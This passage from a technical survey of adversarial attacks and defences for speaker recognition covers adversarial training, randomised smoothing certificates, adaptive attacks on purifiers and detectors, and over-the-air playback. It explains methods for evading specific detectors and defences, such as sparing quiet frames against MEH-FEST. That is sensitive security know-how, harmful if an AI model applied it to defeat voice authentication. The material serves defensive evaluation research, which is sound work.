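HAT beat ordinary PGD training by about three points, much less than the gap between the two studies, where the same ten-step PGD training gave 43% in one and 75.55% in the other. The number of attack steps explains little of this gap, because Pal and colleagues found fairly stable accuracy from 10 to 100 steps. But they trained for 200 passes over the data with a different optimiser, while Jati and colleagues stopped after 30, so the training schedule probably mattered more than the hybrid loss.

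### The costs of adversarial training

In both studies, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about two points, which is a large loss for an accurate system. In the study by Pal and colleagues, PGD training raised the error rate on clean speech from 0.45% to 2.70%, a sixfold increase. HAT made about five times as many errors on clean speech as the undefended network.

The protection also fades when the attack is larger than the one used in training. Pal and colleagues trained at a limit of 0.002 and tested at limits up to 0.01. Accuracy fell steadily as the limit grew.

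Adversarial training can also fail against a different kind of perturbation. The PGD-trained network of Jati and colleagues identified the speaker correctly in only 9% of recordings under an $\ell_2$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They suggest that training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit does not make a network robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations. That may be right, but this attack also has no fixed limit on perturbation size and searches for the smallest change that works. The training may have forced it to use louder perturbations, which accuracy alone would not show.

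Neither study tested a verifier, so the figures in the table do not show how often one would accept an impostor. Wang and colleagues had applied a related method to verification in 2019, but Jati and colleagues point out that Wang's team tested it only against FGSM and altered the acoustic features instead of the audio.

Modern verifiers are also far larger than the 2020 network. ECAPA-TDNN has 29 times as many parameters, and its usual training set, VoxCeleb2, has about 24 times as much speech. After retraining, the service would normally have to recompute every customer's stored reference, because embeddings from the old and new networks may not be comparable. If it has not kept the enrolment recordings, it would have to ask every customer to enrol again.

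The 2026 study by Bai and colleagues did not compare the purifiers with an adversarially trained ECAPA-TDNN. Later chapters cover adversarial training combined with input transformations, and joint training for speaker and speech recognition.

### From noisy copies to a guarantee

A network trained to withstand known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, including those from attacks not yet invented. It resembles the voting defence, but the verifier accepts or rejects each noisy copy separately and the majority decides.

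Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the majority decision has a probability of at least $p$ on a random noisy copy, with $p$ above one half, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority decision. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a Gaussian distribution lies. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 for $p = 0.99$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result for classifiers in general in 2019.

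The noisy copies form a cloud around the recording, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. Say the verifier rejects 99% of an impostor's cloud. The attacker's best case is a flat boundary between rejection and acceptance, lying straight across the path. For 99% of the cloud to be on the near side, that boundary has to be 2.33 standard deviations away, and the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of it is across. Any other boundary takes at least as large a perturbation. After a shift of size $r$, the share of copies still rejected is at least

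$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

so a perturbation half as large as $R$ still leaves at least 88% of the copies rejected.

An identifier with many enrolled speakers has more than two possible answers. If the leading name has probability $p_1$ and the runner-up $p_2$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

With only two answers, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$ and this becomes the first formula.

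Like the noise defence, the guarantee is useful only if the verifier works well on noisy speech. Joshi and colleagues used a form of randomised smoothing as their noise defence. They note that the proof covers only the $\ell_2$ norm, although the defence also did well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks in their tests.

### How far the guarantee reaches

With $\sigma = 0.01$ on a waveform whose largest possible amplitude is 1, and $p = 0.99$, the radius is

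$$R = 0.01 \times 2.326 \approx 0.023$$

Bai and colleagues gave their $\ell_2$ attacks a budget of 6,400, again presumably in 16-bit units. In those units, a perturbation that uses the full budget is roughly 33 dB weaker than three seconds of speech at the level in their tests, which fits the average of more than 30 dB that they report. Dividing by 32,768 converts the budget to 0.195, so the guarantee covers about 12% of it.

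The system cannot know $p$ exactly. It has to estimate a lower bound from a finite number of copies, and this caps the radius even when every copy gives the same answer. Allowing a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, the best possible results at $\sigma = 0.01$ are:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p$ | Radius | Share of the 0.195 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.90 | 0.013 | 7% |
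| 688 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.032 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.038 | 20% |

Using ten times as many copies adds only a few percentage points. Covering the whole budget at this noise level would take about $10^{85}$ copies. Even running 688 passes through ECAPA-TDNN one after another on a data-centre graphics card would take about four times as long as the recording itself.

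The radius grows in proportion to the noise level $\sigma$. With $p = 0.99$, covering the whole budget needs $\sigma = 0.084$, about four times the highest $\sigma$ in the 2026 tests. At the speech level in those tests, the noise would have about four times the power of the speech, and a verifier is unlikely to answer correctly on as many as 99% of the noisy copies.

The guarantee looks even weaker against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which can change every sample. A radius of 0.023 is 762 in 16-bit units. This covers a change of 3.5 units per sample when spread evenly over the 48,000 samples of a three-second recording, compared with the 30 that Bai and colleagues allowed. For a ten-second recording, it covers only 1.9 units per sample.

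### Certified speaker identification

In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues applied smoothing to ECAPA-TDNN. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) had already used smoothing to certify a speaker gender classifier in a speaker identification case study, although Korzh, Karimov and colleagues say they know of no earlier provable guarantees for speaker recognition.

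Their method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting decisions. It finds the two enrolled references closest to the average $g(x)$, which are $c_1$ for the best match and $c_2$ for the runner-up, and computes

$$\phi = \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1 - c_2\|_2} + \frac{1}{2}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ replaces $p$, but it is seldom close to 1. In an invented example, the averaged embedding has a dot product of 0.6 with the correct speaker's reference and 0.2 with the runner-up's, and the two references have a cosine similarity of 0.3. The identification is clear, but $\phi$ is only 0.67 and the radius is 0.0044.

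The published radii are about that size. Korzh and colleagues enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each and tested three-second recordings, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and up to 100,000 noisy copies. For each radius, they plot the share of recordings for which the system names the correct speaker and that answer is guaranteed beyond that radius. At this noise level, the plots for ECAPA-TDNN extend only to radii of about 0.004 to 0.006, which is 2% to 3% of the budget in the 2026 attacks. Spread over three seconds, even a change of 0.006 is less than one unit per sample.

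Korzh and colleagues report that the standard method, which counts how often each speaker is named across the noisy copies, certifies larger radii than their own. But their method needs only embeddings, not a classifier for a fixed set of speakers.

Smoothing raised the EER of ECAPA-TDNN from 0.34% to 0.89%. Computing a certificate took about 120 seconds, 40 times the length of a three-second recording. That delay might be acceptable when comparing networks in a laboratory, but not at a login.

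The stated confidence also needs care, because the method estimates the distance to every enrolled speaker and each estimate can be wrong with probability $\alpha$. Korzh and colleagues give the chance that at least one estimate is wrong as $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$ for $K$ speakers, which is 67% with their default settings of $\alpha = 0.001$ and $K = 1{,}118$. The true error rate is probably much lower, since the inequality they use is conservative. A stricter $\alpha$ of one in a million would lower the figure to about 0.1%, probably without much change to their results, which varied little with $\alpha$.

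Korzh and colleagues say the method cannot certify verification because it needs two enrolled speakers to compare. Majority voting does not need two speakers, since verification has two possible answers, accept and reject.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate shows only that a decision is stable. If the verifier mistakes an impostor's natural voice for the owner's, the majority vote can certify that mistake. The guarantee also does not carry over to another recording of the same speaker, even a genuine one, as Korzh and colleagues point out.

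At login this matters more, because the system can certify only the recording it receives. If it accepts a recording with a certified radius of 0.023, a perturbation smaller than that cannot have caused the acceptance, but one eight times larger could have. The larger perturbation might also have pushed the recording so far past the threshold that nearly all its noisy copies pass too, in which case the system would certify the adversarial recording.

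The guarantee doesn't cover cloned voices or most ordinary changes to sound, such as echo or a different microphone. Even delaying a recording by one sample, which nobody can hear, usually changes the waveform by far more than the certified radius.

The radius also depends on how the system scales and processes the audio. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, tested a network that recognises short spoken commands. At $\sigma = 0.01$, it gave a correct, certified answer for 92.65% of recordings, with a median radius of 0.032. Their figures imply that they scaled recordings to an average amplitude of 1, so this radius covers only perturbations at least 72 dB weaker than the speech. The worked example's radius of 0.023 is smaller but gives a stronger guarantee, because at the level of the 2026 verification tests it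 covers perturbations about 52 dB or more below the speech.

If the noise is added to the spectrogram instead of the waveform, the certificate covers changes to the spectrogram but doesn't directly cover changes to the audio. On environmental sounds, Park and colleagues certified 68.42% of recordings this way and 65.53% with noise on the waveform, but the guarantees differ. Processing after the noise is added also affects the certified share, which fell from 92.25% to 80.05% at $\sigma = 0.0025$ when they clipped the noisy commands to the range from −1 to 1.

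The certified radius is a lower limit on the size of the perturbation an attacker needs, and real attacks may need a much larger one. Korzh and colleagues found that their networks, smoothed or not, withstood PGD at perturbations much larger than the certified radius, though they caution that a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

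## How the defences fare against attackers who know them

Most of the purifiers and detectors in the earlier chapters were tested on perturbations computed against an undefended verifier. These tests show whether a perturbation made for one system still works on another, but not what happens when the attacker has a copy of the defence and accounts for it when computing the perturbation.

Evaluators assume the attacker has a copy of the purifier because a defender can rarely rule it out. Some purifiers are free to download, including the trained AudioPure model that Bai and colleagues used in 2026. A service that relies on keeping its purifier secret has to replace it if it leaks, and may not notice the leak.

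### Computing the attack through the defence

Let $g$ be the purifier, so that the verifier's decision depends on $s(g(x+\delta))$. The two kinds of attacker maximise different scores within the same limit:

$$\text{non-adaptive: } \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} s(x+\delta) \qquad\quad \text{adaptive: } \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} s\big(g(x+\delta)\big)$$

If $g$ is a neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through it as through the verifier, and needs no new method. White-box tests of adversarially trained networks are already adaptive, because they attack the retrained network, which is itself the defence. A query attack adapts automatically if the defence is on while the attack runs, as it was when Chang and colleagues tested added noise.

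Random defences are harder to attack because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise. Evaluators deal with this by averaging over $R$ independent draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} s\big(g_r(x+\delta)\big)$$

Suppose raising one sample slightly increases the score by 1 unit on average, but the measured effect varies between draws with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the right direction only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the right direction 98% of the time, but each step takes 100 times as much computation.

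Other defences have no useful gradient. With quantisation, a tiny change to a sample usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Evaluators then use a differentiable substitute. They apply the real rounding when they compute the score but ignore it when they compute the gradient. This works as long as the rounded value stays close to the original.

A defence can look strong just because it keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. The damaging perturbations still exist, and an attacker with a better search method will find them. The vocoder that Joshi and colleagues tested, for example, lost most of its protection once the attack used the exact gradient.

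If an adaptive attack does worse than a non-adaptive one, the adaptive attack is probably flawed. An attacker who knows the defence can always submit the non-adaptive recording instead, so extra knowledge should never make the best available attack weaker.

### Which of 22 transformations survived

Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of noise, filters and codecs appeared in an earlier chapter, repeated their tests with adaptive attacks. Of the 22 transformations they studied, 14 process the waveform and 8 are versions of a new method, feature compression (FeCo), which works on the acoustic features.

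FeCo uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group short windows of speech with similar measurements, then replaces each group with its average. The version that did best reduces the number of windows to a fifth. K-means starts from randomly chosen points, so the same recording gives a different result each time.

Four of the seven attacks were FGSM, PGD and two forms of the Carlini–Wagner attack, all of which use gradients. The other three were FAKEBOB; SirenAttack, which searches with a swarm of candidate perturbations; and Kenansville, which removes parts of the speech signal until the system gives a wrong answer. The target was again the ten-speaker closed-set identifier.

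| Transformation | Adaptive attacks that use gradients | Adaptive attacks that use only outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Defeated by averaging | Held, except against Kenansville |
| FeCo | Defeated by averaging or a stronger attack | Held |
| Quantisation | Weakened by the substitute gradient | Weakened |
| Codecs with a variable bit rate | Defeated by the substitute gradient | Resisted FAKEBOB and SirenAttack |
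| Codecs with a constant bit rate | Mostly held against the substitute gradient | Weakened |
| Smoothing and frequency filters | Weakened or already ineffective | Mostly weakened |

Only the constant-rate codecs mostly held against white-box attacks, and they did so because the attack approximated them poorly. Chen and colleagues used the simplest possible approximation, which treats a codec as if it returned its input unchanged. That is nearly true of quantisation and variable-rate codecs. Constant-rate codecs change the waveform much more, partly because their output is no longer aligned in time with the input, so the approximation points the attack in the wrong direction. The researchers suggest that a closer approximation might succeed, but leave it to future work.

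Two other results show that damaging perturbations still exist for these codecs. FAKEBOB needs no gradient from the codec, and when it ran with constant-rate AAC on, the share of recordings whose speaker was identified correctly fell from 76.4% to 23.1%. The Carlini–Wagner attack with no fixed limit on loudness also succeeded often, by using larger perturbations. Its signal-to-noise ratios were 32.67 dB against constant-rate AAC and 34.70 dB against constant-rate MP3, about 20 dB lower than without a defence. These ratios are still similar to those of the 2026 attacks on ECAPA-TDNN, which averaged more than 30 dB.

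A defence's weakness to adaptive attacks can also appear only at a larger perturbation limit. At 0.002 of full scale, SirenAttack gained nothing by taking average smoothing or downsampling into account. At ten times that limit, the adaptive version reduced accuracy to zero against both defences, while the non-adaptive version left it at 42.9% with average smoothing and 53.3% with downsampling.

An attacker who knows a defence in detail does not always need an elaborate attack. Chen and colleagues designed an attack on FeCo that repeats each window so that the clustering would undo the repetition. It did worse than simple averaging because the clusters came out in an unpredictable order. An attacker cannot realistically guess that order, since one second of speech allows more than $10^{107}$ random starting choices for the clustering. With averaging, the attacker looks for a perturbation that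 works for most of those choices.

Chen and colleagues also say that the tests by Joshi and colleagues made added noise look like a more robust defence than it is, because the tests did not properly account for the noise's randomness.

### Adding adversarial training

A transformation that fails by itself might still help a network trained to withstand attacks. Chen and colleagues built six of the transformations into a network that identifies 251 speakers and trained each version on ten-step PGD attacks. They then attacked each one adaptively, averaging over 50 draws for the random transformations. The table gives the percentage of recordings named correctly:

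| Training | Genuine speech | 100-step PGD | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 95.67 | 53.83 | 85.63 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, with quantisation | 95.74 | 64.08 | 79.84 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial, with added noise | 95.57 | 59.22 | 94.69 | 39.80 |
| Adversarial, with average smoothing | 93.59 | 43.12 | 83.55 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial, with median smoothing | 92.76 | 44.13 | 76.38 | 0.17 |
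| Adversarial, with downsampling | 95.32 | 44.06 | 79.91 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial, with FeCo | 97.81 | 85.50 | 98.08 | 39.94 |

Smoothing and downsampling made the adversarially trained network easier to attack with PGD. Adding FeCo improved every measure, including accuracy on genuine speech. Chen and colleagues attribute this to FeCo's random clustering, which gives the network more varied examples to learn from. Adversarial training alone gave no protection against Kenansville, which changes speech in a very different way from the PGD perturbations used in training.

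FeCo's lead shrank when the researchers tuned the attack. On 1,000 of the test recordings, they varied the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size. With 275 draws and smaller steps, accuracy with FeCo fell from 85.50% to 60.62%. Accuracy without FeCo fell only from 53.83% to 47.0%, so FeCo's advantage dropped from 32 points to less than 14. The attack on FeCo did need much more computation, with 27,500 passes through the network per recording compared with 100. That would slow down someone attacking thousands of accounts, but probably wouldn't stop an attacker preparing one recording for one valuable account.

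A single adaptive attack therefore gives only an upper limit on a defence's accuracy under attack. The 85.50% accuracy was measured with an attack that included the defence and averaged over its randomness, and it was still 25 points too high.

### A detector and an attacker who avoids it

Detectors face the same problem. Chen (2022), in *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, tested one against two adaptive versions of FAKEBOB. (This Chen is a co-author of the noise study by Chang and colleagues.)

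The detector, MEH-FEST, relies on the perturbation covering the whole recording, including the pauses. It measures the energy above 7 kHz in 32-millisecond frames and keeps the lowest value. A genuine recording nearly always has at least one frame with almost no energy at those frequencies. In one example, the FAKEBOB attack raised the lowest value about 250-fold.

Chen set the threshold at three standard deviations above the average for 480 genuine recordings. The detector then raised no false alarms on 120 other genuine recordings and missed one of 1,872 FAKEBOB recordings made against GMM verifiers. It takes about 3.4 milliseconds per recording.

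An attacker can avoid the detector by making the perturbation quieter. When Chen cut the limit on its size from 0.002 to 0.00025 of full scale (about 8 units in 16-bit audio), the detector missed 93.16% of the attacks. But the attack's success rate fell from 90.24% to 42.06%, and generating the whole set took 144 hours instead of 31. Adding faint noise before the verifier reduced the success rate further, to 7.35%. But FAKEBOB had generated those recordings with the noise switched off, so the 7.35% doesn't measure success against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

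Leaving the quietest frame unchanged works better for the attacker. The lowest energy then matches that of the original recording, so the detector detects nothing unusual. This restriction hardly affected the attack, which succeeded in 90.66% of cases and took 3% longer.

The defender can respond by measuring the second-quietest frame, the attacker by sparing that one too, and so on. In each row of the table, the attacker spares $n$ frames and the detector measures the next one:

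| Frames spared | Attack success | False alarms | Attacks missed | False alarms, new threshold | Attacks missed, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.24% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 1 | 90.66% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 10 | 90.03% | 1.67% | 0% | – | – |
| 20 | 86.81% | 2.5% | 60.26% | 5.83% | 0.43% |
| 30 | 85.37% | 0% | 100% | 15.83% | 17.52% |
| 40 | 81.70% | 2.5% | 100% | 23.33% | 23.50% |
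| 50 | 76.86% | 5.83% | 100% | 34.17% | 32.48% |

The usual way of setting the threshold stops working at about 20 frames. Some genuine recordings probably have so few pauses that their 31st-quietest frame contains speech, and a handful of these can push the threshold far too high. Chen chose the new thresholds by hand after examining these cases. Even with these thresholds, the detector misclassifies about a third of both genuine and attacked recordings when the attacker spares 50 frames.

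The table also favours the defender, who always chooses a detector after learning how many frames the attacker has spared. A real service has to choose before the attack. Chen points out that sparing $n$ frames evades any version that measures the $n$th-quietest frame or a quieter one. An attacker who spares 30 frames therefore evades all the versions that worked well in the table and still succeeds 85% of the time.

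Both attacks use a simple rule to avoid the detector's measurement. A stronger attacker would include the detector in the attack's objective, and Chen and colleagues warn that this might defeat trained classifiers as well.

### Noise and diffusion under adaptive attack

Bai and colleagues computed gradients through the purifier and ECAPA-TDNN together, using 50 steps of MI-FGSM. They scored the resulting recordings twice, with the purifier in place and with it removed. The entries are EERs in percent:

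| Purifier | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack | Same adaptive recordings, purifier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.35 | – | – |
| Added noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.80 | 41.60 | 2.40 |
| AudioPure | 3.85 | 10.40 | 8.60 |
| PnP-Gaussian | 6.70 | 53.30 | 1.20 |
| PnP-Diff, one step | 4.45 | 11.15 | 14.60 |
| PnP-Diff, two steps | 4.10 | 9.35 | 2.70 |
| PnP-Diff followed by AudioPure | 4.35 | 11.95 | 14.60 |
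| PnP-Diff followed by its own denoiser | 5.45 | 20.60 | 5.10 |

Every purifier did worse against adaptive attacks, but by very different amounts. Plain noise, which had the best result against non-adaptive attacks, rose to an EER of 41.60%, and PnP-Gaussian did worse than chance. AudioPure and both versions of PnP-Diff stayed near 10%, still about eight times the verifier's error rate on genuine speech with no defence.

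Two-step PnP-Diff has the lowest adaptive EER, but it beats AudioPure by only 21 of the 2,000 impostor trials and 21 of the 2,000 owner trials, which could easily be chance. It also adds much louder noise than the one-step version. The signal-to-distortion ratio drops from 13.09 to 3.67 dB, and Whisper's WER on attacked recordings rises from 6.15% to 9.61%.

The adaptive results include no neural codecs. Testing them would take a substitute gradient, as it does for quantisation.

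### What the adaptive results do to the case for noise

Bai and colleagues claim that forward noise provides most of a diffusion purifier's robustness, based only on non-adaptive attacks. They did not test the forward-only version of AudioPure against adaptive attacks, but plain noise at σ = 0.01 is a close substitute for it.

Under the non-adaptive attack, where attackers do not know about the defence, plain noise and AudioPure both lower the equal error rate (EER) by about 65.5 percentage points, so the noise accounts for all of AudioPure's benefit. Under the adaptive attack, where they do know, AudioPure's EER is 59 points below that of the undefended system and plain noise's is only 28 points below, so random forward noise alone cannot explain AudioPure's result.

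The paper's broader conclusion, that a purifier does not need the reverse process, is better supported. One-step PnP-Diff has no reverse step and comes within a point of AudioPure. Adding AudioPure's denoiser to it did not help, and adding the more effective denoiser nearly doubled the EER under adaptive attack.

AudioPure's reverse step may give real protection, or it may only make the gradient less useful to an attacker. The evidence for the second explanation is that the step removes almost none of the noise, so its output is nearly the same as its input. An attacker could therefore compute the gradient as if the step did nothing, as evaluators do with quantisation. The attack would then be almost identical to the one on plain noise, which reached 41.60%.

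A small change to the waveform can matter because the perturbation itself is more than 30 dB weaker than the speech. A neural network in the gradient's path doesn't necessarily obstruct the gradient. The adaptive attack completely defeated PnP-Gaussian, which uses the same type of network as PnP-Diff.

The paper does not report running the recordings that defeated plain noise through AudioPure, a simple test that could help settle the question. If AudioPure's EER rises towards 40% on those recordings, the reverse step was mostly obstructing the gradient. If it stays near 10%, the step probably does remove something that matters.

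The attack also may not have handled the randomness properly, since Bai and colleagues do not mention averaging over noise draws. Their version of MI-FGSM may have done some averaging anyway, because its momentum setting adds each new gradient to the sum of all earlier ones. If every step used fresh noise, the last steps combined nearly 50 draws, which is still much less averaging than using many draws at every step. When Chen and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with added noise, accuracy kept falling until they used about 50 draws per step. With that much averaging, the EERs of about 10% could be considerably higher.

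The 41.60% EER for plain noise could also be too high. The same recordings gave an EER of only 2.40% without the noise, so the perturbation hardly worked on its own. This would happen if the perturbation were fitted to one particular sample of noise, and such a perturbation would fail at a real login, where the noise is new. It is unclear from the paper whether the test used fresh noise. The attack may instead have found a weakness that appears only in noisy speech, in which case fresh noise would not stop it.

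### Scoring with and without the purifier

The gap between those two EERs suggests a possible defence, in which a service scores each recording before and after purification and accepts it only if both scores reach the threshold. Most of the recordings that get past plain noise or PnP-Gaussian would then probably fail on the unpurified score. Score-change detectors, which use the same two scores, might also catch these recordings because their scores rise after processing instead of falling.

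This would help less with one-step PnP-Diff. The attack on it targeted only the purified score, yet the EER was higher without the purifier (14.60%) than with it. An attacker who knew about the double check would target both scores at once. That is harder than raising either score alone, but Bai and colleagues did not test how much harder, and their detection rates of about 95% all come from attacks designed without accounting for the purifier.

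## Attacks through the air and safeguards around the verifier

The attacks in the earlier chapters reached the verifier as digital files, exactly as the attacker had computed them. A voice assistant or a door lock takes sound only from its microphone, so the attacker has to play the recording through a loudspeaker. Playback changes the sound, so the verifier may respond differently than it did to the file.

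The way audio enters the system also gives the defender more options. Without changing the verifier, a service can refuse audio from an unknown source, look for signs of a loudspeaker, hide its scores, limit attempts and ask for a second proof of identity.

### What playback does to a perturbation

To a first approximation, the microphone picks up

$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n = h * x + h * \delta + n$$

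Here $h$ describes what the loudspeaker, room and microphone together do to a single click, and $n$ is background noise. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound.

The verifier therefore receives $h * \delta$ instead of the perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker computed. Loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others, and walls and furniture create echoes. An echo that travels 34 cm further than the direct sound arrives about a millisecond later, or 16 samples at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate. Each sample of the perturbation overlaps with others that the attacker meant for a different moment. Loudspeakers and phones also distort sound in ways this formula leaves out, such as noise suppression.

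Background noise can drown out what remains of the perturbation. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, played some of their test recordings at about 75 dB. A perturbation 30 dB weaker would reach the microphone at 45 dB, roughly the sound level of a quiet office. The noise in an ordinary room can therefore act a little like the noise defence. An attacker can make the perturbation louder, but then people nearby are more likely to notice it.

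### A dataset of played recordings

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, from September 2025, introduced AdvSV 2.0, a collection of 629,735 adversarial recordings totaling about 800 hours. The researchers computed PGD attacks on audiobook recordings of 5,669 speakers. In a soundproof studio, they played the altered audio through three loudspeakers costing $50 to $300 and recorded it on three phones costing $310 to $900, with the phone 30 cm from the loudspeaker.

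They also trained a neural network to predict how a recording would sound after playback, and used its predictions in a second version of the attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two of the four verifiers. The figures for played recordings are averages over the nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone:

| Target | Attack computed on | Sent as a file | Played aloud | Played aloud, with predicted playback |
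|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | ECAPA-TDNN | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | The three other verifiers | 70.3 | 57.8 | 75.8 |
| RawNet3 | RawNet3 | 100 | 33.5 | 66.9 |
| RawNet3 | The three other verifiers | 88.9 | 79.5 | 80.8 |

Playback helped protect only RawNet3 from an attacker who had a copy of the verifier. It did nothing to protect ECAPA-TDNN, the x-vector network or the ResNet. The researchers attribute this difference to RawNet3 working directly on the waveform, while the other three start from measurements of energy in frequency bands. Those measurements discard most of the fine timing that echoes disturb, which probably helps the perturbation survive playback.

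RawNet3's advantage does little to help a defender, though. After playback, attacks computed on the other three verifiers fooled it more than twice as often as attacks computed on RawNet3 itself, so an attacker without access to RawNet3 would do better than one who has a copy but doesn't account for playback when computing the attack.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the perturbation could change each sample by up to 328 units, eleven times the limit in the 2026 tests on ECAPA-TDNN, and the studio had almost no noise or echo. Even in the studio, the success rate of the ordinary attack on RawNet3 ranged from 21.6% to 48.3% depending on the devices, and the $90 loudspeaker produced higher success rates than the $300 one with every phone. Success rates would probably be lower in a noisy kitchen, but the dataset has no recordings from ordinary rooms.

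### A detector trained only on genuine speech

The same researchers built a detector, CODA-OCC, that learns what genuine speech looks like and refuses anything too different. It takes its measurements from wav2vec 2.0, a general speech model, and maps each recording to a point $f(x)$. Training gathers the points for genuine recordings into a small sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$. At login, the detector refuses a recording if

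$$\|f(x) - c\| > R$$

The early layers of wav2vec 2.0 mostly represent sound, and later ones represent phonemes and words. CODA-OCC trains a separate sphere for each layer to avoid mixing these kinds of information. It needs no adversarial examples, and it doesn't depend on which verifier the attacker targeted, because it ignores the verifier's score.

The weakness of this approach is that unfamiliar genuine speech can also fall outside the sphere. The researchers trained on audiobooks and tested on both audiobooks and VoxCeleb2, which consists of noisier speech from YouTube. To reduce false alarms, they gave some versions genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings during training and pulled the spheres for the two collections together, a step called domain alignment. The baseline is a score-change detector with a vocoder:

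| Detector | Attacks missed | Genuine audiobooks flagged | Genuine VoxCeleb2 speech flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder | 30.0% | 5.2% | 17.3% |
| One sphere | 38.1% | 8.0% | 65.7% |
| One sphere per layer | 18.2% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| One sphere, with alignment | 14.0% | 5.0% | 20.9% |
| CODA-OCC (both additions) | 11.2% | 2.6% | 19.9% |

CODA-OCC missed far fewer attacks than the vocoder, which depends on the score of one particular verifier. But it flagged a fifth of the genuine YouTube speech, even after training on other recordings from that collection. The 33.2% in the third row is a better guide to conditions the detector has never encountered. Overall, CODA-OCC flagged 11.3% of genuine recordings. At that rate, if one login in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would come from an attack.

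CODA-OCC may partly detect the playback equipment instead of the perturbation. At least nine in ten of the adversarial test recordings had gone through a loudspeaker and a phone in the studio, while none of the genuine ones had. Detecting the equipment would still help against played attacks, but a real customer's voice also reaches the service through a phone. Playing unaltered recordings through the same equipment would show how much of the result comes from the equipment.

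### Tests on commercial assistants in 2023

Commercial verifiers, unlike laboratory ones, are not open to inspection. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tried published attacks on the voice assistants of the time. They computed 20 FAKEBOB recordings against two older designs, a GMM and an i-vector system, and all 20 fooled their target systems when sent as files. For playback, they raised the perturbation until it was about as loud as the speech, but none of the recordings fooled Siri, Google's assistant, Samsung's Bixby or an open-source ECAPA-TDNN verifier.

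With 20 attempts per assistant, a true success rate of 14% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Another possible explanation, simpler than a robust verifier, is that the assistants ignored FAKEBOB's recordings as too noisy. When Wang and colleagues mixed white noise into recordings of the owner saying the wake word, with the noise 5 dB weaker than the speech, Siri responded to only 20% of them and Bixby to none. FAKEBOB's perturbations were louder than that.

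All three assistants woke up to a plain recording of their owner when there was little noise, so an attacker with a recording of the wake word did not need an adversarial perturbation.

Cloned voices had mixed success. They all fooled the open-source verifier, but clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby. Clones from services that trained on many samples of the victim did better, though at least half of them still failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a verifier tied to a fixed phrase also learns how its owner says it. Alexa checked the speaker only for some operations, such as purchases, so anyone could wake it. (Whether a device checks the speaker over the whole command matters for the next chapter.)

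The researchers also tested attacks on speech recognition, which show how far results on files can differ from results on devices. Each entry is the number of successes in ten attempts:

| Attack | What it does | Google's online service, as a file | Google Home, played aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Commands | Makes a command sound like noise to people | 9 | 1 |
| Time inversion | Reverses short stretches of a command | 9 | 2 |
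| Devil's Whisper | Hides a command in music | 10 | 0 |
| SMACK | Changes rhythm and intonation | 8 | 4 |

Google Home may use a different recogniser from the online service, so playback may not explain the whole gap. When Wang and colleagues mixed a clearly spoken command into the same music and played it aloud, the recognisers identified it every time, so the music did not block Devil's Whisper. The researchers suspect that processing inside the devices removed the hidden command. SMACK, which adds no noise that such processing could remove, held up best.

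These results are for products as they were in 2023, and other attacks from that year did better. The 2025 dataset paper describes QFA2SR, a transfer attack that needs no queries, as significantly effective against commercial services and voice assistants.

### Checking where the audio comes from

The first safeguard outside the verifier is to make it hard to submit a file. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logging in to federal computer systems. The July 2025 edition requires any service that compares biometrics centrally to authenticate the sensor or the user's device before capturing a sample. The sample must then travel over a protected channel. If this works, an attacker can no longer inject a computed file and has to go through the microphone.

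Liveness detection tries to tell a person from a loudspeaker. Some detectors look for the frequency pattern that a loudspeaker leaves in the sound. Others use several microphones to measure how the sound spreads, or have the phone emit ultrasound and listen for reflections that reveal how the user moves while speaking.

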